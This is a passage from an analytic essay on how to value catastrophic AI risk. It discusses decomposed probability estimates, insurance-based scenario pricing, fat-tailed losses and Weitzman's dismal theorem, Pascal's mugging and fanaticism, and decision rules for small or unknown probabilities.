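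They accept this but note that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong. The analyst's 90% confidence in the model is a guess, and so is the 10% risk if the model fails. That seems right. By the same arithmetic, anyone who put a 10% weight on a story that implied a 10% chance of an alien invasion would get a 1% chance of one, so the averaging helps only people who have some reason to take the alarming model seriously. Those people should also average over the possible effects of a regulation, including the possibility that it makes things worse.

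### Why the typical estimate can be far below the mean

Many people estimate AI risk by splitting it into steps and multiplying the probabilities. Bates, whose background is in health economics, argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) that this misleads them when they are very unsure about each step. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps by which an out-of-control AI could permanently disempower humanity. On average they gave 97% for strong incentives to build such systems, 73% for safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and 57% for the AI gaining enough power to disempower almost everyone. Multiplying the averages for all six steps gives 18.7%.

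Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%. The geometric mean of all 5,000, which gives very small values much more weight than an ordinary mean does, was about 1.6%.

The results are so low because the steps' probabilities are multiplied together, and one doubtful step can greatly reduce the product. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%. If one of them falls to 10%, the total drops to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% brings it back only to 1.3%.

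As a smaller example, suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 90% or 10%. The four combinations give 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. The median and the geometric mean are both 9%, but the 81% combination raises the ordinary mean to 25%. If the catastrophe would cost $80 quadrillion, the expected loss is 25% of that, or $20 quadrillion.

Bates calls 1.6% the best estimate of the risk, but it is the wrong number for a cost-benefit analysis. The ordinary mean of the simulations stayed close to 15% because the risk was 50% or more in roughly 5% of runs. The choice between these figures matters because in Jones's baseline, counting all ten years of spending, safety spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. Bates doesn't claim that 1.6% is the right number for this purpose, and expects most safety measures that were worth buying before to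 remain so. Bates mainly advises spending more on finding out whether we live in a dangerous world or a fairly safe one.

Even the typical figure depends on how Bates mixed the answers. Drawing each step from a different person assumes that people's answers to different steps are unrelated. If people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about all of them, the two-step example has only two possible results, 81% and 1%, and the mean rises to 41%. The method also assumes that a catastrophe needs every step in one chain. If several routes could each lead to disaster, one high probability would be enough to make the overall estimate high, and the typical estimate would rise instead of falling.

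### Checking the routes to disaster

In November 2026, two writers in Breakthrough Journal argued that people should examine how each disaster would happen before they put a number on it. They had spent years criticising apocalyptic claims about the environment and found the same habits in the debate about AI. Their main example is a 2025 RAND study of how AI might cause extinction. The RAND researchers ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although hundreds of millions or even billions might die. But they thought an AI might secretly make enough of some extremely potent greenhouse gases to cause extinction. The Breakthrough writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also build more warheads.

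If AI could build nuclear warheads, the RAND researchers should have counted nuclear war as another route to extinction.

The writers are more persuasive when they argue that extinction is the wrong standard, since a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be catastrophic even if many people survived. They would rather study how criminals, governments and other groups might misuse AI, and they see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. They say the alarming incidents happened when developers were deliberately testing a system's limits, much as engineers push a prototype aircraft to extremes. Such tests can reveal what needs fixing, but they can't show how often a system would fail in normal use.

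### Asking insurers to price a story

Insurers have some experience with disasters that have never happened, and *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying it to AI. The paper argues that the first problem, before anyone chooses a probability, is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. People also tend to assume that the worst event they know of is the worst that can happen, a habit the writer Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem.

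Their remedy is to write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and have underwriters price them. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it through the New York subway, exposing 5,000 passengers. The underwriters estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. An agency combines their estimates with evidence from real events, publishes the result, and writes the next story. The story writers and the underwriters work independently, so the people who invent a disaster don't estimate how likely it is.

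The underlying model comes from insurance. If catastrophes of some type arrive at random, the total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of events so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. If λ events happen a year on average, the expected loss per year is λ times the average Z. Analysts can do this for each type of catastrophe and add the results.

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to price but also less likely. An attack on those particular trains on that particular morning will almost certainly not happen, so an underwriter has to use the story to represent a whole class of attacks. The probability then depends on how broad the class is, and if two stories belong to the same class, the total may count the same danger twice. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that the categories must not overlap, but deciding where each one ends takes judgement.

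Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) turn the idea into a proposal for the US government in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. Their model is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires all but the smallest insurers in the programme to estimate their losses. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. The whole programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year, so a similar one for AI would pay for itself if it saved one American life a year.

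The Treasury asks insurers to estimate the losses from an attack, but not its probability. In one modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion. If such an attack happens once a century, the expected loss is about $2.4 billion a year, and if it happens once in 10,000 years, it is about $24 million a year. The exercise doesn't help a government choose between those figures. An AI version would also need the probability estimates from *Dark Speculation*, which would face the same objections as any other forecast.

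Insurers may not be much better than anyone else at estimating these probabilities. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* (2026) reports that an American insurance standards body released a template that excludes damage from generative AI, and that several large insurers asked regulators to let them exclude such threats. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the retreat to a lack of data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are, and notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Carpenter and colleagues answer that terrorism also looked uninsurable in late 2001 and that insurers now cover it across the United States. But the federal government pays most of the terrorism losses above a high threshold, so insurers can profit without knowing how likely the worst attacks are.

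*Dark Speculation* concedes that AI disasters might trigger one another and become far larger than most terrorist attacks. An insurer can limit its exposure by capping what each policy pays, but society has no such cap. The paper's model simply assumes that the average loss from a catastrophe is finite.

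## What happens when no upper limit can be put on the loss?

The average loss from an accident can be infinite even though every accident does finite damage. This happens when the size of the worst accidents grows faster than their probability shrinks.

The Pareto distribution gives the simplest example. If the smallest possible loss is 1, the chance of a loss greater than x is x^(−a), where a is called the tail index. Lowering a from 2 to 0.5 raises the chance of a loss greater than 100 from one in 10,000 to one in ten.

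Suppose an analyst sets a cap, C, and counts any larger loss as C. The expected loss is then

1 + ∫ x^(−a) dx, with x running from 1 to C

The first term is there because every loss is at least 1. The integral adds each further unit of loss, weighted by the chance that the loss reaches it.

| Cap | a = 2 | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.99 | 5.6 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 1.9999 | 10.2 | 199 |
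| 1,000,000 | just under 2 | 14.8 | 1,999 |

With a = 2, the expected loss stays below 2 for any cap, so the choice of cap hardly matters. With a = 0.5, raising the cap from 100 to 10,000 makes the expected loss about ten times as large, and nothing in the calculation justifies stopping there, so the choice of cap determines the result.

The distributions in all three columns have fat tails, which means that extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get larger. But the expected loss is infinite only if the tail index is 1 or less.

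### Why past disasters are a poor guide

*Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) compares the normal distribution, or bell curve, with a Pareto distribution whose tail index is 3. The chance of a value more than three standard deviations above the average is 0.13% under the normal distribution and 1.5% under the Pareto. For more than ten standard deviations, the chance is less than one in 10²³ under the normal distribution and about one in 1,000 under the Pareto.

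The strength of hurricanes seems to have a thin tail, because new records barely beat old ones. Patricia, for example, broke the record for low air pressure in 2015 by about 1%. The damage hurricanes do is much more uneven. Katrina did 10% more damage than the next worst American hurricane since 1980, which did 44% more than the one after that. Under the bell curve that best fits the damage figures, one storm in 100 would cost more than $31.1 billion, but three of the 71 storms up to 2017 cost more than that.

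A loss that breaks the record will on average be twice the old record if the tail index is 2, and 11 times if it is 1.1. If losses from AI accidents have a fat tail, someone who prepares for the worst accident so far could be badly underprepared.

### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed how fat tails could overwhelm cost-benefit analysis, a result he called the dismal theorem.

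Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a time about two centuries from now. He asks how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the future. If today's consumption is 1 and future consumption is C, the extra unit is worth C^(−γ) times as much to people then as a unit is to us, where γ is the coefficient of risk aversion. With a γ of 2, it is worth 100 times as much to people who have a tenth of our consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people who have a hundredth. The amount to give up today is the average of C^(−γ) across all possible outcomes, weighted by probability and adjusted for impatience.

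If growth follows a bell curve and everyone knows how wide it is, that average is finite. But people have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations. Each possible width gives a different bell curve, and a sensible forecast is a weighted average of them all. The very wide curves get little weight, but they supply most of the extreme outcomes. The resulting forecast looks almost exactly like a bell curve in the middle and has a fat tail. If y is the logarithm of the fall in consumption, the probability of an extreme y shrinks only in proportion to

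y^(−(n + k))

where n is the number of observations and k measures what people knew beforehand.

If n + k is 10 and γ is 2, a fall in consumption to one 485-millionth of today's level is about 1,000 times less likely than a fall to one 22,000th, because it is twice as deep in logarithms. But an extra unit of consumption would be worth 485 million times as much after the deeper fall as after the smaller one. The mismatch grows as the falls get deeper, and the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. More data only moves the point at which the value starts to rise faster than the probability falls. Taken literally, this result implies that people should give up any amount today for one guaranteed unit later.

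Weitzman removes the infinity by setting a floor on consumption, below which people die. He ties the floor to λ (lambda), the unmeasured value of civilisation from his 2007 paper. When γ is 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. If λ is 100, which is roughly the value of a statistical life divided by consumption per person, the floor is about 1%. He thinks λ must be much higher for a whole civilisation, and he proves that the amount people should give up grows without limit as λ rises.

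He gives an example with a γ of 2, a λ of 1,000 and a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. People should be willing to pay 83% of their consumption to avoid it. For a probability q, the share in this example is

λq / (1 + λq)

A λ of 100 would lower it to 33%, and a λ of 10,000 would raise it to 98%. A government could therefore use this method to justify anything from a large tax to giving up nearly everything.

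Weitzman concluded that the less anyone knows about the chance of an extreme disaster, the more it should count. He put the burden of proof on analysts who leave out such disasters, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict AI. But Weitzman admitted that he didn't know how much extra caution followed from his theorem.

### How special are the conditions?

The climate economist William Nordhaus thought Weitzman raised an important problem but relied on very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he argues that a fat tail leads to an infinite result only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk.

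Suppose the chance of consumption falling below a tenth of today's level is one in 1,000, the chance of it falling below a hundredth is one in a million, and so on. With a γ of 2, multiplying each probability by the value of an extra unit of consumption at that level gives 0.1 for the smaller disaster and 0.01 for the larger one. Deeper disasters add less and less, so the total is finite. With a γ of 4, the products are 10 and 100, and the total grows without limit. Weitzman gets an infinite result for any positive γ because he gives the logarithm of consumption a fat-tailed distribution, which makes near-total ruin much more likely than in this example.

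Nordhaus also objects to treating zero consumption as infinitely bad. Under Weitzman's original assumptions, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10²⁰, which no society would do.

Nordhaus examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to see how fat the tail might be. He estimated a tail index of about 4.2 for falls of at least 15%, and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He concluded that, with an index of 3, the theorem would hold only if γ were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find.

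That threshold seems to be one too high. Nordhaus's index measures how quickly the chance of a fall of at least a given size shrinks as that size increases, so the total becomes infinite once γ reaches the index itself. The estimate of 2.4 for the worst disasters has a margin of error of 0.75, so it doesn't safely rule out the theorem even at Weitzman's γ of 2. The data also come from countries that had neighbours to trade with and receive aid from, so they may be a poor guide to a disaster that hits everyone.

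His most useful objection is that Weitzman's theorem leaves out policy. If the worst asteroids are too large for anyone to deflect, they should not affect how much we spend on deflection, however much they add to the expected loss. He suggests checking how the best policy changes as an analyst includes rarer events. A planner who ignores earthquakes rarer than one in 100 years might keep buildings 100 metres from a fault. If including rarer earthquakes barely changes that distance, the planner can stop adding them. If the distance keeps growing to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, without ever levelling off, there is no best policy.

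### Putting a limit on how bad things can get

*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) finds several of these objections weaker than they look. Some critics had argued that an infinite value for the first unit of safety doesn't mean society should give up everything. If people could store food that was certain to survive, the first sacks would remove the danger of having nothing, and later sacks would be worth much less. Millner accepts the logic but doubts that anyone can make such a guaranteed transfer, since cutting emissions only makes extreme warming less likely. When he builds this into the model, even the total amount worth paying can be infinite. Using the damage estimates from Nordhaus's climate model and a fat-tailed forecast of warming whose tail no policy can thin, he finds that this happens whenever γ is above 1.5.

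Stored food would be even less useful against human extinction because nobody would survive to eat it, so only lowering the chance of extinction would help.

Millner does accept the objection about infinitely bad outcomes. He removes the infinity by replacing Weitzman's utility function with one that gives zero consumption a very low but finite value. The result still depends on a parameter that controls how bad zero consumption is. In his example, the value of a guaranteed future unit of consumption changes by a factor of about 100 million as that parameter goes from 0.001 to 1, but very little above 1. Conte and Kelly report that some estimates of the parameter are far above 1 and others are negative, so nobody knows whether it lies in the range where the result is stable.

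Millner adds that, once utility has limits, sufficiently unlikely events can't change which policy is best, but how unlikely they have to be depends on how bad the worst outcome is. If extinction is a billion times as bad as paying for some safety measure, the measure is worth buying even if it lowers the chance of extinction by only two in a billion.

He also shows that society's total can be infinite even if every individual's is finite. Suppose half of all people consider a catastrophe twice as bad as some ordinary loss, a quarter consider it four times as bad, an eighth consider it eight times as bad, and so on. Each group adds the same amount to the average, so the average grows with the population. Among 8 billion people, the single most fearful person would count about as much as the 4 billion least worried. If a government valued extinction by averaging everyone's answers, a few people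 could therefore determine the result.

Another difficulty is that Weitzman's model effectively measures the average wellbeing of whoever is alive, but a disaster that nearly eliminated consumption would also kill most people. Millner prefers to add up how far each person's wellbeing is above or below some minimum level. Because fewer people would be alive to suffer the worst outcomes, an infinite total is less likely. But under this method, a starving group of survivors could count as worse than nobody at all, which many people would find hard to accept.

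### Testing the theorem on climate models

In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) looked for fat tails in three models that the US government had used to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They ran each model 100,000 times with different assumptions and estimated the tail index of the results. An index below 1 means the average is infinite, as in the Pareto example. The table gives the results from one of their six estimation methods, with γ = 1.

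| Yearly impatience (δ) | DICE | PAGE | FUND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.6 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 9.0 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 3% | 17.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

The theorem fails in DICE and PAGE but holds in FUND unless people discount the future heavily. The models differ partly because of how their builders wrote them, so the test is better evidence about modelling choices than about the climate. In DICE, damage takes a share of consumption that can never reach 100%, while in FUND damage can take all of it. PAGE's builders put upper and lower limits on the uncertain inputs, which helps to keep its tail thin.

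Anthoff and Tol also analysed 2,786 published estimates from 148 papers. Their tail index was about 1.2, too close to 1 to rule out an infinite average. The published version, *Testing the dismal theorem* (2022), calls this "qualified support" for the theorem. But the spread of published estimates partly measures how much economists disagree rather than the range of possible damage.

Weitzman (2013), in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, no longer defends the literal result of his theorem. He calls it "absurd" because no society would pay an infinite amount to avoid one unit of carbon dioxide. He also admits he has no good answer to why the tail should be fat in the way the theorem requires. He treats the theorem as a warning that analysts should examine extreme outcomes even when they know very little about them. This warning is much easier to defend than the original claim, but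 it doesn't tell a government how much to spend.

### What carries over to AI

Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in his 2009 list of other possible catastrophes, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement", but neither analysed them. Weitzman did suggest how to decide which dangers the theorem applies to. He was less worried about asteroids, because astronomers have plenty of data on them, and about genetically modified crops, because countless natural mutations have not produced a plant that takes over the world. Climate change worried him more because people had neither kind of reassurance about it, and AI looks more like climate change in this respect.

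Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to explain why AI losses might have a fat tail. In his model, a system stays safe until some quantity, such as computing power or the strength of an attack, crosses a threshold. The system then jumps to a dangerous state, and the loss depends on how far the quantity overshoots the threshold. In Perrier's main example, the jump grows with the square root of the overshoot, so if the loss is proportional to the jump, doubling the loss takes four times the overshoot. Very large losses are then common only if very large overshoots are common. The fat tail comes mainly from Perrier's assumptions about overshoots, and he notes that there is little data on AI risk.

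AI also differs from the Pareto example because it can't kill more people than exist. Suppose, for illustration, that deaths from serious AI accidents follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a cap of 8 billion. With a tail index of 2, the expected toll is just under two deaths per accident, and extinction contributes almost nothing to it. With an index of 0.5, the expected toll is about 179,000 deaths per accident, and half of that comes from a 1-in-89,000 chance that everyone dies.

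The cap makes the expected number of deaths finite, but somebody still has to decide how bad extinction is. If each death in an extinction counts 100 times as much as an ordinary death, because it also ends civilisation, the expected loss becomes about 50 times as large with an index of 0.5 but hardly changes with an index of 2. An analyst therefore needs both the chance of reaching the cap and the value of what would be lost there, and no amount of data on smaller accidents can supply that value. Weitzman's 83% example has the same problem without a fat tail, since it contains only one disaster and its answer depends entirely on λ and the 0.5%.

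For climate change, the exact amount people would pay to remove the danger may not matter much. Conte and Kelly cite an estimate that a carbon-free economy would cost 7.4% of world output. If people would pay more than that, the policy is the same whether they would pay 10% or 90%. There is no comparable price for making AI safe, and not building AI would mean losing its benefits.

### When the gains have a long tail too

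In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider futures ranging from human extinction to unprecedented growth and abundance, and describe their probabilities as highly uncertain. If both the gains and the losses have fat tails, the expected value of AI may be undefined.

Suppose AI is equally likely to bring a gain or a loss, and each follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.5. An analyst who caps both at 10,000 gets an expected value of zero. Capping losses at 100 and gains at 10,000 gives plus 90, and swapping the caps gives minus 90. Two analysts could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether AI is good or bad on balance if they chose different caps. Without caps, the expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

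The problem is less serious if the gains are only money, because the losses outweigh the gains once γ is high enough to cap the value of wealth. But that cap doesn't apply in the same way to much longer lives or a larger future population. An analyst who counts trillions of future people when estimating the loss from extinction should also count them among the gains if AI might help them exist.

People can still compare some policies when the totals have no definite value. A safety test that lowers the chance of extinction and changes nothing else is an improvement whatever caps are used. But a rule that also delays or prevents AI's largest benefits changes both tails, so the choice of caps can again decide whether the rule looks worthwhile.

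## Which decision rule fits tiny or unknown probabilities?

In an expected-loss calculation, a bad enough disaster can outweigh everything else, however unlikely it is. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents this problem as a short comic dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him tenfold the next day. Pascal puts the chance of repayment at perhaps one in 1,000 and refuses. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money, Pascal still refuses, because he finds the larger promise much harder to believe.

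The mugger then claims magical powers and offers happy days of life instead of money. Pascal estimates a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and would keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would make the deal fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which gives Pascal an expected profit of 99 days, and he hands over the wallet.

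Pascal's mistake may be that he stopped becoming more sceptical as the promises grew. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a paper on how US agencies should handle such dangers, makes a similar point about policies. Officials know roughly what a certain kind of policy usually achieves, and the shakier a new estimate is, the more they should rely on that experience instead. Suppose past programmes typically changed the death toll by about s lives in either direction. Someone now claims that a new programme will save X lives, with a margin of error as large as the claim itself. If both follow bell curves, the sensible estimate is

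X × s² / (s² + X²)

With s at 10, a claim of 10 lives shrinks to 5, a claim of 100 to about 1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.1. Beyond a certain point, a larger claim lowers the programme's estimated benefit.

This deals with the mugger but is less convincing for AI. The bell curve gives almost no probability, before any evidence, to a programme saving billions of lives. If the effects of policies have a fat tail, the estimate shrinks much more slowly as the claim grows, and it can even keep rising.

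### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V such that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. Expected value implies this if value has no upper limit, since V only has to be larger than v/ε. By expected value, a donor who could save one life for certain should then let that person die for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of saving slightly more than 10¹⁰⁰ others. Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is absurd, but thinks every way of avoiding it is worse.

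Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain why it is so hard to avoid accepting tiny chances of enormous payoffs. In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of about 99.8%, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%, so each seems worthwhile. But after 50,000 swaps the person almost certainly dies that night, because the final ticket, for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

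Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts every swap reckless, because that person would give up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a big enough one. Someone who refuses a swap at some point is timid, because they turn down any increase in the payoff, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. The only other option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which makes the person's preferences intransitive. If they also prefer the first ticket to the last, they would pay for every swap and then pay again to get the first ticket back.

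Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity is stranger than it looks, even though it follows naturally if value has an upper limit. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A new version saves 10,000 lives instead, except that one time in a hundred it partly fails and saves only 999. The new version is surely better. The next one saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it partly fails, which is better again. After 1,000 such steps, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves nobody otherwise. A timid theory can rank this machine below the original, although every step was an improvement.

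Timid theories also make today's choices depend on events nobody can affect. If the total value of the world has an upper limit, the value of lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty depends on how close the world already is to that limit, which depends in turn on how well things went in distant galaxies long ago. Wilkinson raises the same objection using the example of ancient Egypt. A regulator who put a lower limit on the world's total value would, in principle, have to ask how much the Egyptians suffered before deciding how much an AI disaster mattered.

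AI regulation is mostly about losses, and Beckstead and Thomas note that the puzzle also applies to them. A reckless person would accept a certain disaster to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of a sufficiently larger one. A timid person might prefer a 10% chance of a trillion deaths to a 10.01% chance of a million deaths. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about losses, because extra years of suffering don't seem to matter less when there have already been many.

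But the puzzle requires payoffs that can grow without limit. If an analyst counts only people now alive, the largest possible loss is about 8 billion deaths. At $10 million a life, a one in 10 quadrillion chance of losing everyone has an expected cost of $8, so Pascal's mugger would get very little by threatening to end the world. If the analyst also counts 10 quadrillion future people, the same threat has an expected cost of more than $10 million. Fanaticism is therefore mainly a problem for arguments like Matheny's, which count all future lives, and much less of a problem for Jones's or Shulman and Thornley's.

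*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes that problem harder to dismiss. In it, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a free pint. The stranger argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic, though minuscule, chances that ordinary actions will affect it. If enough future lives are at stake, even giving a stranger a drink can seem worthwhile.

### How good is the defence of fanaticism?

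Wilkinson argues that people's intuitions about small probabilities are too poor to refute fanaticism. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk at all. These findings are a good reason to distrust anyone who ignores a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe, but a much weaker reason to accept a gamble at odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰, since people could misjudge ordinary risks badly and still be right to reject that gamble.

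Wilkinson also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences between gambles or let their choices depend on scale. Someone who puts an upper limit on value might choose a 90% chance of saving two lives over saving one for certain, yet choose saving a trillion lives for certain over a 90% chance of saving two trillion. Wilkinson finds it highly plausible that multiplying every outcome by the same amount shouldn't change which option is better. But many people would want to be more careful with a trillion lives than with one, and they may find it easier to let their choices depend on scale than to accept fanaticism.

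The philosopher Jacob Barrett objects in *In Defence of Moderation* that fanaticism has an implication even its supporters may not want to accept: with some minimal assumptions, any chance of infinite value is better than any finite good. Nobody can be completely certain that infinite value is impossible, so a consistent fanatic would spend their time looking for actions that made it very slightly more likely, and would probably care little about AI safety rules except as a means to that end.

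*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) responds to Beckstead and Thomas more simply, by proposing that we stop using formal decision theory when the values become huge. People managed without it for most of history, and a tool that gives bad results in extreme cases can still be useful in ordinary ones. This seems reasonable, but a government would still need to know where the extreme cases begin and what to use instead.

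### Ignoring very small probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people should use expected value for ordinary decisions but treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise, accepting gambles that look good on average can, with high probability, leave them needlessly poor and close to death. He calls this view Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714.

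One reason for the view is that a person can take only so many gambles in one lifetime. A gambler who repeats a bet often enough will get close to its expected value on average, but someone who takes a few extreme long shots will almost certainly lose them all. Wilkinson replies that so many people make moral choices that their gains and losses can average out even if one person's do not. This reply is less convincing for extinction, which would end everyone's gambles at once.

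Choosing the threshold is harder. Suppose a government ignores anything less likely than one in 10,000. The two-kilometre asteroid that Posner considered had about a one in 250,000 chance of hitting the Earth each year, so the government would ignore it. Over a century the chance is about one in 2,500, so the government would have to take it seriously, even though the annual risk is the same.

If a rule ignores tiny probabilities, its result also depends on how finely analysts divide the possibilities. If they split a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe into 1,000 detailed stories, each with a one in 100,000 chance, they could dismiss every story and conclude that there was no danger. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) starts from this difficulty, that a gamble can consist entirely of unlikely outcomes that no one should ignore. Some ways of deciding which unlikely outcomes to ignore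 bring back fanatical conclusions, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss dominates the decision.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest a fix, though they don't endorse the resulting rule. An analyst ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at the extreme ends, except to break ties. The analyst ignores a disaster only if the combined chance of that disaster and everything worse is below the threshold, so splitting a catastrophe into 1,000 scenarios no longer removes it from the analysis.

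### Is AI regulation a long shot?

The estimates that advocates of regulation cite are far too high to count as Pascalian. AI researchers' median estimates were 5% and 10%, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 40 trillion times the chance Pascal gave the mugger of keeping his promise. A government would have to set its threshold for negligible probabilities extremely high to ignore any of these estimates.

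But a law doesn't remove the whole risk. If a law lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.999%, it has only a one in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. A government that applied Monton's rule to that number with a threshold of one in 10,000 would ignore the law. Under the repaired version, the law's benefit counts almost in full, because the chance of the catastrophe itself is well above the threshold. So people who agree to ignore small probabilities can still disagree about AI laws if some apply the threshold to the chance of the catastrophe and others apply it to the reduction a law would bring.

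The first reading makes more sense, because small changes add up. If each of 100 laws lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points, a government that dismissed each one as too small would miss a full percentage point of risk reduction. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes a similar point about seatbelts. Someone who takes 50,000 car trips in a lifetime and has a 1% chance of dying in a crash faces an average chance of one in 5 million per trip, but wearing a seatbelt is still sensible as part of a habit that lowers the overall risk. The author doesn't think this justifies any sacrifice at all for a one in a million chance of a huge payoff, since most such gambles aren't part of a habit that will probably pay off.

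American airbags save about 5,000 lives a year, so they lower the average American's yearly chance of death by roughly one in 68,000. Under Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, $10 billion of AI safety research would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by about the same amount over a decade. Probabilities this small are normal in safety policy. But the airbag figure comes from accident statistics, while the figure for AI research would be a guess. Having to guess is a bigger problem for AI policy than fanaticism, because it arises even when everyone agrees that small probabilities should count.

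### Three rules for an unknown probability

In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes both argued that some events have no probability that people can calculate. Economists call this Knightian or deep uncertainty. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, accepts that it exists and that it may apply to AI. He borrows an example from the political theorist Jon Elster, who said a political scientist could state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it.

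Regulators can sometimes decide without knowing the probabilities. Sunstein says a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million should go ahead if its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, since even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This reasoning doesn't work if a technology might cause anything from no harm to human extinction and bring anywhere from zero to trillions of dollars in benefits.

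Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't help much either. Sunstein calls this arbitrary. If an analyst lists "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", each gets 50%. If the analyst instead lists "catastrophe through misuse", "catastrophe through accident" and "no catastrophe", the chance of a catastrophe rises to two-thirds without any new evidence about AI.

Suppose a government has to permit or restrict a powerful kind of AI without knowing whether it is dangerous. If the government permits it, society gains 20 units of wellbeing if the AI is safe and loses 1,000 if it is dangerous. Restriction keeps half of the gain and prevents the catastrophe. The government's best guess is a 0.5% chance that the AI is dangerous, but it considers anything from 0.1% to 3% plausible.

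| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | Expected value at 0.5% | Worst outcome | Expected value at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 20 | −1,000 | 14.9 | −1,000 | −10.6 |
| Restrict | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A government that follows expected value uses its best guess of the probability and permits the AI, because 14.9 is more than 10. It would restrict the AI if that guess rose above about 1%.

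Under maximin, the government chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Permitting could lead to a loss of 1,000, while restricting gains at least 10, so the government restricts. It would do the same if the chance of danger were one in a trillion, because maximin doesn't use probabilities.

A government that is averse to ambiguity behaves like Lashkari's cautious planner and judges each option by the worst probability it finds plausible. Permitting the AI then has an expected value of −10.6, so the government restricts it. But if it learned that the chance of danger was at most 0.9%, permitting would be worth 10.8 and it would permit the AI, while a government using maximin still would not. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out this approach formally in 1989. In general, an option's value is

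V = the lowest expected value over all plausible probabilities

If only one probability is plausible, V is the ordinary expected value. If every probability from 0% to 100% is plausible, V is the value of the worst outcome, and the rule becomes maximin. A government's choice among the three rules therefore depends on how much it thinks it knows about the probability.

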